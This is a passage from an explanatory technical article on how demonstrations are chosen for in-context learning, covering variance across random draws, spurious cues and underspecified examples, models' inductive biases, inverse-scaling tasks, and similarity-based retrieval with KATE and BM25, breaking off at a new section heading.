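# Choosing which demonstrations to show a language model: retrieval, diversity and active selection

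## What demonstrations do and why their choice matters

Given some text, a large language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it answers by adding one token at a time. The user's text is called the prompt. One way to give the model a task is to write a few worked examples in the prompt, each pairing an input with its correct output, and then add a new input with the output left blank. The worked examples are called demonstrations, and the new input is called the query. In-context learning means performing a task from demonstrations in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights (the numbers set by training).

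The practice spread with GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020 and which could do this without any training aimed at it. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a prompt that contains three translation examples and then the word "mountain", which GPT-3 follows with the German word. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on data from the task. The survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that fine-tuning requires access to the weights, computing power and enough labelled data, and that many users lack at least one of these. A prompt needs only a handful of examples, so it matters a lot which ones are chosen.

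Demonstrations show a language model how inputs map to outputs. They also convey which labels are allowed, what sort of input to expect and how to lay out an answer, according to earlier research summarized in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). For strong models on reasoning problems, demonstrations may help mainly by showing the layout. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked solutions mainly aligned the output format, and that retrieved demonstrations usually did no better than an empty prompt. This finding concerns problems the model can already solve, and it probably applies less to a task with a private convention that the model cannot guess, such as a company's own scheme for sorting complaints.

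### The selection problem

Call the collection of labelled examples the pool and write it as P = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, where each x is an input and each y its correct output. A selector is any procedure that picks k examples d₁, …, dₖ from the pool, with k usually far smaller than n. For a query x, the model then produces an answer ŷ according to

ŷ ~ p(y | d₁, …, dₖ, x),

which is, give or take the letters, how *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) states the problem. When the answer runs to several tokens, Liu and colleagues write its probability as a product, p(y | C, x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | C, x, y₍<ₜ₎), where C is the string of demonstrations and each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The weights are the same for every choice of C.

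Luo and colleagues define the selector's goal as picking the demonstrations that make the correct answer most probable. Nobody can compute this directly for a real query, because the correct answer is unknown. Testing every set of demonstrations on queries with known answers is feasible only for very small pools. Six examples yield 15 sets of four, but the 67,000 training sentences of SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences marked positive or negative, yield about 50 trillion sets of three. The order of the demonstrations also affects the answer. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) treats the exponential growth in the number of possible sets as the key difficulty.

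Practical selectors therefore optimise a proxy that is easier to compute. The proxy may be similarity to the query, diversity (how different the chosen demonstrations are from one another), coverage (how many of the query's parts appear in the chosen set), or an estimate of how much an example would reduce uncertainty about the task. Some selectors score one example at a time and take the top k, while others score a set as a whole. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) argues for scoring whole sets because demonstrations can each be relevant to the query but together omit something the answer requires.

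A selector can run once for a whole task, so that every query gets the same k demonstrations, or run again for each query. Luo and colleagues describe using a fixed set as the early practice, in which people wrote the demonstrations by hand or drew them at random from training data. A fixed set doesn't require a pool, since someone can write the examples, and a person can read the entire prompt before anyone relies on it. Per-query selection suits tasks whose queries vary a great deal, but it requires a pool. It also produces a separate prompt for each query, and nobody reads them all, so a systematic fault in the selector can go unnoticed for a long time.

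All of this assumes that the outputs y₁, …, yₙ already exist. Often only the inputs do. For example, a company might have ten thousand customer messages but only enough money to pay someone to label fifty. The selector must then choose which inputs to label without seeing any outputs, a task researchers call selective annotation. Qiu and colleagues cite work on selective annotation and active example selection in which representative, varied or informative examples beat random ones.

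### How much the draw matters

Demonstration selection became a research topic because Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 varied with the demonstrations it was shown. They drew demonstrations at random from the training set five times, and tested GPT-3 on the same test sentences each time. Its accuracy was 94.6%, 95.0%, 95.8%, 93.9% and 86.9%. The worst draw produced about three times as many errors as the best (13.1% versus 4.2%).

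An unlucky draw can greatly reduce accuracy, but five draws are too few to show how often this happens, and four of them give accuracies within two points of each other. Sampling error is not a plausible explanation for the outlier, because with about 1,800 test sentences, the standard error of an accuracy near 94% is roughly 0.6 points.

GPT-3 is long out of date, and SST-2 is now an easy test. In *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026), GPT-5.2 answered SST-2 directly, without written reasoning, and scored 94.53% with no demonstrations and 95.99% with four. Demonstrations therefore gave a strong recent model about a point and a half on this task. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained far more on a harder task, detecting irony in tweets (from 49.13% to 61.73%), but lost three points on sorting questions by type. These comparisons are between some demonstrations and none, so they do not measure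 how much results differ from one set of demonstrations to another.

The closest counterpart to the five GPT-3 draws for 2026 models is a test with images. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, showed 19 models four labelled portraits, two real and two AI-generated, and had each model judge 198 others. They repeated the test with five random sets of four.

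- gpt-5.5 ranged from 72.3% to 89.0% across the five sets.
- gpt-5.6-sol averaged 92.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, and fell to 84.5% on its worst set.
- claude-fable-5 averaged 91.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Better models therefore still showed a spread as wide as GPT-3's, at least on this task. Kim and colleagues call it an upper bound on the effect of the examples, since each draw also slightly changed which portraits the models judged. Some of the spread is also noise. When they resubmitted identical prompts to gpt-5.5, 9.1% of its answers changed, compared with 11.4% when the examples changed, so the examples could have caused few of the changes. For claude-sonnet-4.6 the figures were 1.5% and 6.8%, so the examples clearly mattered for that model.

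Correctly labelled demonstrations can still lower a model's accuracy, so removing mislabelled or sloppy examples is not enough to make any selection work. In a test on SST-2, Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 demonstrations and replaced some or all of them with edited sentences, changing the labels to match. For example, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence calling a film wonderful, and its label from positive to negative. Each prompt also included an explicit instruction to do sentiment analysis. When all 32 demonstrations were edited ones, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, on ordinary sentences fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Using neutral facts instead, such as facts about sunrises, reduced accuracy only mildly, so the larger drop was not simply a failure to identify the task. The accuracy of the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models, from 2026, barely changed.

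Qiu and colleagues define the utility of a demonstration as the model's error rate without it minus the error rate with it, so even a correct demonstration can have negative utility.

### Putting a number on similarity

A selector that looks for examples resembling the query needs a way to compute resemblance. The standard tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that similar texts get nearby numbers. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, sets out the steps. An embedding model splits the text into tokens and computes a list of numbers for each token in the light of its neighbours. It then combines those lists into one, often by averaging them. The result usually has a few hundred to a few thousand entries, whatever the length of the text. To compare two embeddings u and v, most systems take the cosine of the angle between them,

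cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A selector can embed the pool in advance, embed each query as it arrives, and rank the pool by cosine; Liu and colleagues proposed retrieving demonstrations in essentially this way.

An embedding model's training determines which texts it places close together. Baidya gives the example of a model trained to place paraphrases close together, which may not place a question near its correct answer because the two share so little wording. In Baidya's benchmark, models trained on sentence similarity were much worse at retrieving documents than models trained for retrieval, and the training objective mattered more than model size.

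In classification, a near neighbour of the query can easily have the opposite label. According to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), texts on the same subject get cosine similarities within a band typically only 0.05 to 0.10 wide, even when they express opposite sentiments. For example, "The room was spotless" and "The room was filthy" have the same subject and nearly the same words, and differ only in sentiment.

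### When the examples fit more than one rule

The intended rule is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the writer of a prompt has in mind. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the output in the demonstrations but is not part of that rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a case from ordinary training, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis very well in the data but would be absent when the network was needed to make a diagnosis.

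D'Amour and colleagues mostly study a subtler failure, which they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The data may then provide no basis for choosing the predictor the designers wanted. They found that networks trained identically except for the random seed could score alike on this held-out data but behave differently on tests for particular weaknesses.

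The same problem is worse in a prompt with four demonstrations, because four examples exclude very few rules. Demonstrations are underspecified when they fit two or more different rules equally well. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) built such sets and found that GPT-3 models preferred some rules over others, for example sentiment over punctuation.

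The following pool of six short reviews is invented. The intended label is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The last two columns show the outputs of two candidate rules, "1 if the review is positive" and "1 if the review is about a film".

| | Review | Label | "Positive" | "About a film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A wonderful film | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | The acting was superb | 1 | 1 | 1 |
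| C | The soup was cold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | The soup was salty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | A dull film | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | The pasta was superb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Query | The soup was wonderful | ? | 1 | 0 |

Both rules give the correct labels for A, B, C and D. The labels are only numbers, so nothing in those four examples favors sentiment over subject matter, yet the two rules give different answers to the query. Other rules also fit the four examples, such as "0 if the word *soup* appears". The two rules in the table give different outputs on E and F, which makes E and F disambiguating examples for those rules. The label of either one excludes "about a film".

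Suppose someone tries to find out which rule a model has picked up by measuring its accuracy on 100 new reviews from the same source. If 49 of them praise films, 49 criticize restaurants, one criticizes a film and one praises a restaurant, the intended rule scores 100% and the rule "about a film" scores 98%. The accuracies of two rules can differ by no more than the share of test inputs on which they disagree, because on all the others they are both right or both wrong. Here that share is 2%. A real model also makes other mistakes, and GPT-3's accuracy varied by nearly nine points between random draws, so an evaluator could not tell from a two-point gap which rule the model had picked up.

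A diagnostic test set avoids this problem by including only inputs on which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, a model that labels every film review positive and every restaurant review negative would score zero on a test set containing only negative film reviews and positive restaurant reviews.

Capable models can reach right answers by unintended rules. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles in which a few demonstrations show how one coloured grid turns into another, and required both the answer and the rule behind it. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the colours that appeared least often, sorted their numerical codes, and returned the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

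About 27% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and 7% of human participants'. The human figure is uncertain because Beger and colleagues could not classify roughly a fifth of the people's rules. A model's written rule may also differ from whatever produced its answer, although the two matched in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

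## Which rule a model follows when its examples fit several

When several rules fit the demonstrations equally well, the demonstrations alone don't determine which one the model follows. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) builds such cases from word pairs. "University: 大学" fits translation from English into either Japanese or Chinese, because 大学 is correct in both. "Onion: 玉ねぎ" fits only Japanese. "Menu: menu" is a correct translation into French but also fits the rule "repeat the word".

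Bayes' theorem offers a simple picture of what decides. For two rules r₁ and r₂ and a set of demonstrations D,

P(r₁ | D) / P(r₂ | D) = [P(r₁) / P(r₂)] × [P(D | r₁) / P(D | r₂)].

The first factor on the right is the odds between the rules before the model sees any demonstrations. The second compares how well the rules predict the labels. If both rules fit equally well, the second factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Reviews A to D in the six-review pool therefore leave the odds between "positive" and "about a film" unchanged, as would a hundred more reviews that praise films and criticize restaurants. Review E, "A dull film" with the label 0, shifts the odds towards "positive". If each rule gives its predicted label a probability of 90%, E multiplies the odds in favour of "positive" by 0.9/0.1, which is 9.

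Real models may not follow this formula, but it is still useful for comparison because it separates a model's existing preference from the evidence in the demonstrations.

### Measuring the preference

Chenglei Si, Dan Friedman and colleagues measured such preferences in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They used two binary features of a text, h₁ and h₂. The first was always the dataset's own label, such as positive or negative sentiment, and the second was an alternative, such as whether the review ended with an exclamation mark. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations in random order, eight with both features equal to 1 and eight with both equal to 0, so either feature predicted every label. The labels were bare digits, and the prompt contained no instruction.

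The model then labelled 1,200 test texts on which the two features disagreed. For each feature h, the researchers computed

h-accuracy = (1/|T|) Σ 1[f(x) = h(x)],

where T is the set of test texts, f(x) is the model's answer, and 1[·] is 1 when the equality holds and 0 when it doesn't. The two accuracies always add up to 100%. A score near 50% shows no overall preference, though a model that guesses at random would get the same score. Si and colleagues averaged each result over three random sets of demonstrations and corrected for the models' tendency to favour one digit over the other.

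In January 2023, they tested two versions of GPT-3, Davinci and text-davinci-002, the second of which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. On reviews, both usually followed sentiment rather than the alternatives, which were length, punctuation, capital letters, particular words, and whether the review was of a film or a restaurant. Averaged over these alternatives, Davinci followed sentiment on 89.3% of test texts and text-davinci-002 on 97.3%.

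Davinci and text-davinci-002 differed on tasks with two texts. In natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, davinci followed the implication on only 31.9% of test items and text-davinci-002 on 66.1%. One alternative rule was word overlap, meaning that every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Davinci followed overlap 69.5% of the time, and text-davinci-002 39.2%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the two models followed the correct answer on 38.2% and 73.4% of items, respectively. On toxic comments, neither model had a clear preference. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks, in which case its better scores partly reflect familiarity with the benchmarks.

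One of the feature pairs tested, sentiment against film or restaurant, also appears in the six-review pool. text-davinci-002 followed sentiment on 92.4% of the test reviews for that pair, so it would very probably have labelled "The soup was wonderful" 1. Davinci followed sentiment on 56.1%, which is close to chance. Two models could therefore learn different tasks from the same four reviews.

### Changing the model's mind

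A preference for sentiment helps only if sentiment is what the user wants. Si and colleagues therefore separately tested four ways of steering a model towards a chosen feature. They replaced the digits with meaningful label words such as "positive" and "negative", or put an instruction describing the feature at the top of the prompt. They also tried adding a one-sentence explanation to each demonstration, for example that the review ends with an exclamation mark, so the answer is 1. The fourth method replaced half of the 16 demonstrations with disambiguating examples. In the review pool, steering a model towards "about a film" with this method would mean including E with the label 1 and F with the label 0.

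The table shows accuracy on the chosen feature without any intervention, then the change in percentage points with intervention. The two columns for the dataset's own label leave out the review tasks, where the models already followed that label.

| | Towards dataset's label: Davinci | Towards dataset's label: text-davinci-002 | Towards alternative: Davinci | Towards alternative: text-davinci-002 |
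|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on Davinci, which had not been trained to follow them. The last column matters most because it shows cases where the user intends a rule that the model tends not to follow. Eight disambiguating examples raised text-davinci-002 from 30.5% to 51.6%, although the rule it tended to follow now gave the wrong label for half of the demonstrations. By the formula above, with 90% confidence per label, eight such examples should multiply the odds in favour of the intended rule by 9⁸, or about 43 million. With explanations, the model reached 64.3%, even though the demonstrations still fitted both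 rules.

The averages combine very different results. The eight examples raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on the intended rule from 7.6% to 99.3% when that rule was "film or restaurant", but only from 0.9% to 2.0% when it was final punctuation.

Perhaps the model simply couldn't detect some of these features. Si and colleagues suspect as much for word overlap. But length points to a genuine preference as well. With explanations, text-davinci-002 sorted toxic and harmless comments by whether they exceeded 40 words with 96.4% accuracy. On reviews, with the same threshold and the same kind of explanation, it managed 57.4%. It could judge length well enough where it had no strong preference for another feature, and did much worse where sentiment competed. (Lengths close to the threshold might explain part of the gap.)

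With this model, a disambiguating example worked well when the intended rule was one the model readily inferred, and hardly at all otherwise. This limits how much any algorithm for finding such examples could have helped. Stating the rule also takes less effort than searching for examples, and for text-davinci-002 it worked slightly better on average. Word overlap was an exception, where an instruction lowered accuracy from 39.2% to 35.4% while disambiguating examples raised it to 51.9%.

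### Kinds of cue

Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey, separate the preferences a model brings with it from the cues it picks up in the demonstrations. Their main kinds of cue in demonstrations are these:

- **Words.** A word, symbol or repeated phrase goes with one label, as "soup" goes with 0 in reviews A to D.
- **Concepts.** A subject goes with one label whatever the wording, as films go with 1 in the same four reviews.
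- **Overlap.** In tasks with two texts, shared words predict the answer.
- **Position.** The answer always stands in the same part of the text, such as the opening sentence.
- **Style.** Texts with one label are written in, say, Shakespearean English.
- **Label frequency.** One label appears more often than the others, and the model leans towards it.

A selector that scores examples one at a time can't account for label frequency, because that is a property of the whole set. It also can't detect the association between "soup" and 0. Each soup review is a good demonstration on its own, and the cue arises only when all the soup reviews in the prompt are negative.

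### Planted cues and natural ones

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested how much a cue harms a model's accuracy if the model picks it up. They used four demonstrations and added a common word or a neutral sentence, such as "This is a shortcut", to the end of those with one of the labels. They then added the same words to test texts with the other label. A model that had linked the words to the first label would answer wrongly.

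The table shows results for OPT, a family of open models from 2022. The first column of figures gives accuracy on unaltered film-review sentences from SST-2. The other columns show how many points accuracy fell, including on a task where the model had to copy out a film director's name and the cue was a marker around the name.

| Model | SST-2, unaltered | SST-2, word | SST-2, sentence | Product reviews, sentence | Director's name, word |
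|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1% | −5.8 | −21.8 | −49.8 | −15.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1% | −0.8 | −27.4 | −58.6 | −13.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5% | −8.5 | −23.6 | −49.2 | −6.8 |
| OPT-13B | 96.0% | −20.6 | −33.7 | −34.6 | −6.6 |

Two controls indicate that the drop in accuracy comes from the link between cue and label. Adding the words only to the demonstrations changed accuracy by less than five points, and adding them only to the test texts changed it by less than four.

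Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models exploit shortcuts more, but their results only partly support this. The largest model lost the most accuracy on SST-2, but it lost the least on product reviews with the sentence cue, and the drop on directors' names shrank as the models grew. GPT-2-base, the smallest model they tested, lost little on SST-2 because it was already at chance (50.2%). Song and colleagues repeat the claim about size as a general finding, which is more than this experiment supports.

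In follow-up tests, Tang and colleagues sorted prompts into good, medium and bad by accuracy on a validation set, and found that good prompts did not protect against a planted cue. The performance drop generally shrank as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight. But with eight demonstrations, planting the cue in one did more harm than planting it in four. A selector that lets in a single odd example may therefore hurt performance badly, at least with models of this generation.

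However, the planted cues were unnaturally strong. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, studied cues that occur naturally in well-known datasets for inference, paraphrase and question answering. They drew demonstrations from each ordinary dataset and tested models both on that dataset and on an adversarial counterpart built without its cues. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, on the ordinary data. LLaMA and Alpaca, which were given only demonstrations, lost much less accuracy on the adversarial data than RoBERTa did. Drawing their demonstrations from the adversarial data instead made little difference.

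These results are compatible. Weber and colleagues drew new random demonstrations for each test item, balanced the labels, and included an instruction explaining the task. A cue that holds only somewhat more often than not will usually be weak in a handful of random examples, whereas Tang and colleagues' cue was identical word for word and appeared right beside the label. Random selection probably offers some protection against weak cues. A selector that repeatedly picks examples of one kind could remove that protection by concentrating a cue that is weak in the pool as a whole.

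### An accidental pattern that larger models found

A prompt can contain a perfect cue even if nobody inserted one. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winners they chose from 99 submissions. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The correct answer depends on the bet's expected value, the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

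Each prompt contains ten correctly labelled demonstrations in which people who took good bets won and people who took bad bets lost. The labels therefore fit "was the expected value positive?" and "did the person win?" equally well. The two rules give different answers to the question that follows. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he wins. The expected value is 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.70 dollars, so the decision was wrong, but it counts as right under the rule "did the person win?"

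Small models scored about 50%, as they would by guessing. Larger models from DeepMind and Anthropic scored well below that. McKenzie and colleagues interpret this to mean that the small models could use neither rule, while the larger ones could use the easier, unintended one.

The trend reversed with still larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM at four sizes, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters (weights). In order of size, the models' accuracy was 46.7%, 20.0%, 44.8% and 88.3%. They hypothesize that only the largest model could both do the intended task and ignore the easier one.

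Wei and colleagues also tried adding a complete solved item to the prompt. Its final question is a disambiguating example, since the bet's outcome and its expected value suggest opposite answers. This raised the 62-billion-parameter model from 44.8% to 62.5%, but left the 8-billion one at 21.3%, and the largest slipped to 84.1%. Written reasoning helped far more. When the same solved item included reasoning, the 8-billion model rose from 14.0% to 56.5% and the 62-billion one from 61.3% to 90.8%, while the largest reached 97.1%. Text-davinci-002 also improved more with an example and its reason than with an example alone.

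### What newer models do

McKenzie and colleagues, citing OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), report that GPT-4 did well on Hindsight Neglect. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, another contest task with misleading demonstrations. Most scores were close to perfect, whether the models reasoned briefly or at length.

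This trap no longer works on strong models. But a well-trained model would judge a bet by its expected value even without demonstrations, so the intended rule now matches the model's own preference. Success here therefore doesn't show that a few contradicting examples can override a model's strong preference, as they failed to do with text-davinci-002. The contest organisers had also published the questions, so later models may have been trained on them. On less familiar problems, such as Beger and colleagues' grid puzzles, o3 still reached some right answers by unintended rules.

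Gema and colleagues also tested a case where the model's own assumptions caused errors. They asked models to predict each student's grade, on a scale from 0 to 10, from a record of the student's habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. Without demonstrations, the longer Claude Opus 4 reasoned, the less weight it gave study hours and the more it gave sleep and stress, which predicted grades far less well. Adding eight or 16 randomly chosen students with their grades as demonstrations lowered the error of every model tested, and the predictions of Claude Opus 4 followed study hours more closely. In the reasoning the researchers examined, models looked for the students in the prompt who most resembled the new one.

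That habit makes accuracy depend heavily on which students are in the prompt. In a second version of the data, grades rose with study hours overall but fell with them inside each subgroup of students. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points when the demonstrations came from the new student's own subgroup, 0.5 to 0.65 when they came from a mixture of subgroups, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different subgroup. Letting models reason for up to 20,000 tokens made no difference, probably because demonstrations from one subgroup contain little information about the level of grades in another.

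### Training a model to resist cues

A developer could train a model to discount misleading cues in whatever demonstrations it gets, instead of choosing better demonstrations. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried this with a small transformer trained from scratch on image embeddings to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photographs, waterbirds mostly appeared against water and landbirds against land, so the background was a spurious cue.

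Ordinary training produced a model that ignored its demonstrations. On the kinds of photograph where it did worst, it was no more accurate with 512 examples than with two, because it had stored the bird task in its weights. The researchers then shuffled the numbers in the embeddings for each training prompt, so that no fixed rule could work and the model had to use the examples. They also kept background correlated with bird type in the demonstrations but chose queries in which the two were unrelated, so that relying on the background no longer helped.

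On the bird task, the resulting model beat two standard training methods, one of them designed to resist spurious cues, at almost every number of demonstrations. But when Harutyunyan and colleagues asked it to classify the backgrounds instead, so that the bird became the spurious cue, its accuracy fell to 54.4%. It had apparently learned to ignore backgrounds rather than to work out from the demonstrations which feature was spurious.

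Training on many artificial tasks with different cues produced a more general model, which handled the original bird photographs well without having trained on them. The researchers then strengthened the background cue by adding to each embedding a fixed list of numbers whose sign depended on the background. The model worked until the addition reached about 40% of the average embedding's size. At 100% it failed completely, while the standard methods still gave meaningful results with 32 or more demonstrations.

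## Retrieving the examples most similar to the query

A selector that picks new demonstrations for each query usually starts by looking for examples similar to that query. Liu and colleagues described the standard version, KATE, in 2021, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer selectors.

### KATE step by step

KATE needs a pool of labelled examples and an embedding model, also known as an encoder. It works as follows:

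1. Compute an embedding vᵢ for the input of every example in the pool. This happens once, in advance.
2. When a query arrives, compute its embedding v with the same encoder.
3. Score each pool example by its closeness to the query, using either the negative distance, sᵢ = −‖v − vᵢ‖, or the cosine.
4. Take the k examples with the highest scores.
5. Write these examples and their outputs into the prompt, closest first, and add the query at the end.
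6. Send the prompt to the language model, which in 2021 was GPT-3.

Distance and cosine give the same ranking if every embedding has length 1, because then the cosine is v · vᵢ and ‖v − vᵢ‖² = 2 − 2(v · vᵢ). The ranking uses only the inputs, as *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* notes of such methods in general. The selector can't compare outputs because the query's output is not yet known.

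The order in step 5 hardly mattered. On Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions with short answers, GPT-3 scored 41.6% with the closest example first, 42.8% with it last, and between 42.0% and 42.5% with three random orders. On two other question sets, putting the closest example first worked slightly better.

Liu and colleagues arrived at KATE by comparing GPT-3's performance on 100 Natural Questions items when given the ten nearest examples in the pool and when given the ten farthest. The nearest gave 46.0% exact match (the share of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring articles and punctuation) and the farthest 31.0%. The comparison with random choice on full test sets is more useful, because a hundred questions is a small sample and the farthest examples may well be worse than randomly chosen ones. The general encoder in the table is RoBERTa, a 2019 model with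 no extra training on related tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations | Random | KATE, general encoder | KATE, best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (accuracy) | 3 | 87.95 | 91.99 | 93.43 |
| Describing a table in a sentence (BLEU) | 2 | 28.4 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Natural Questions (exact match) | 64 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Web Questions (exact match) | 64 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA (exact match) | 10 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 |

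BLEU measures how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference text. KATE usually beat random choice by a wide margin, but on TriviaQA, KATE with the general encoder did slightly worse than random choice. Training the encoder further on matching sentences improved results on questions but made them slightly worse on film reviews.

One of the questions shows how neighbours can help. When GPT-3 was given random demonstrations and asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, it named the Library of Congress. KATE retrieved other questions about where things came from. Liu and colleagues print three of them, and two have people as answers, such as Archimedes for the formula for a circle's area. With the retrieved demonstrations, GPT-3 correctly answered "Melvil Dewey". "Where" could refer to a place or a person, and the neighbours showed which kind of answer was right for the dataset.

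Some of the gain on Natural Questions comes from test questions whose answers are already in the pool. Wang, Yang and Wei (2023) noticed in *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models* that some test questions are paraphrases of training questions, so the retriever only has to look up the answer. Liu and colleagues had found that simply returning the answer to the nearest pool question scored 24.0%. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that similar demonstrations explain a task better.

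### Similar meaning and similar wording

The cosine of two embeddings can be high even if the texts have no words in common. BM25, a much older formula from search engines, counts only shared words. For a query q and a pool example d, the usual form is

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) × f(w, d)(k₁ + 1) / [f(w, d) + k₁(1 − b + b|d| / L)],

where the sum runs over the words w of the query, f(w, d) is the number of times w occurs in d, |d| is the length of d in words, and L is the average length in the pool. The constants k₁ and b are often about 1.2 and 0.75. They limit how much a repeated word can add and reduce the scores of long texts. The weight

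IDF(w) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)],

where n of the pool's N examples contain w, is large for rare words and small for common ones. BM25 gives no credit for synonyms, so "film" and "movie" are as different as "film" and "soup".

BM25 does better on some tasks and embeddings on others. In *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* (Rubin, Herzig and Berant, 2021), BM25 did better on all three tasks tested, which required turning requests or questions into a formal notation. In *Unified Demonstration Retriever for In-Context Learning* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2023), embeddings averaged 61.6% and BM25 57.7% across 19 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

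The six-review pool is small enough to rank by hand. The query is "The soup was wonderful", and its correct label is 1. A simple measure of word overlap divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. The table gives this score and the BM25 score, with k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, for each review.

| | Review | Label | Shared words | Word overlap | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
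| C | The soup was cold | 0 | the, soup, was | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1.84 |
| D | The soup was salty | 0 | the, soup, was | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1.84 |
| B | The acting was superb | 1 | the, was | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.85 |
| F | The pasta was superb | 1 | the, was | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.85 |
| A | A wonderful film | 1 | wonderful | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1.66 |
| E | A dull film | 0 | none | 0/7 = 0 | 0 |

BM25 raises review A almost to the top because "wonderful" is the rarest of the shared words. But with k = 2, both measures select C and D, which are both complaints about soup and have the label 0. Comparing embeddings would probably select them too, since texts on the same subject get similar embeddings even when their sentiments are opposite.

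Both demonstrations have correct labels and fit the intended rule. They also fit "always answer 0" and "answer 0 if the word *soup* appears", which both give the wrong answer to the query. With k = 4, word overlap adds B and F. The labels are now balanced, and F rules out "about a film", but "0 if *soup* appears, otherwise 1" still fits all four. Review E is the only one in the pool that contradicts this rule, because it has the label 0 and doesn't mention soup. But E shares no words with the query, so it ranks last and selection by similarity leaves it out.

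A model with a strong bias toward sentiment, such as text-davinci-002, might still answer 1. Other models might copy the labels of C and D, an effect that a later section covers.

### Putting the neighbours' labels to a vote

Liu and colleagues tested what the retrieved examples' labels contribute on IMDB, using SST-2 as the pool and three demonstrations per prompt. Random selection averaged 87.95% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.74 points. KATE with the general encoder scored 91.99%, about one and a half standard deviations better. The researchers then left out GPT-3 and took a majority vote of the three neighbours' labels, which scored 50.20%, about what guessing would give.

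With this encoder, the neighbours' labels carried almost no information about the query's label. GPT-3 had the same labels in its prompt and still got about 92% right, so it can't just have repeated the majority label. The neighbours must have helped in some other way, perhaps through their subject or style.

The results changed when the encoder was fine-tuned on SST-2's sentiment labels. This fine-tuning brings sentences with the same sentiment closer together, so a query's neighbours usually share its label. The vote alone then scored 92.46%, and KATE with the same encoder scored 93.43%, so GPT-3 added only about one point. Accuracy alone can't show whether GPT-3 was still judging the reviews or mostly repeating the labels in its demonstrations.

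The vote is a low-compute test for any selector on a classification task. If it does nearly as well as the full system, the retriever may be doing the classification.

### Training a retriever on a model's own behaviour

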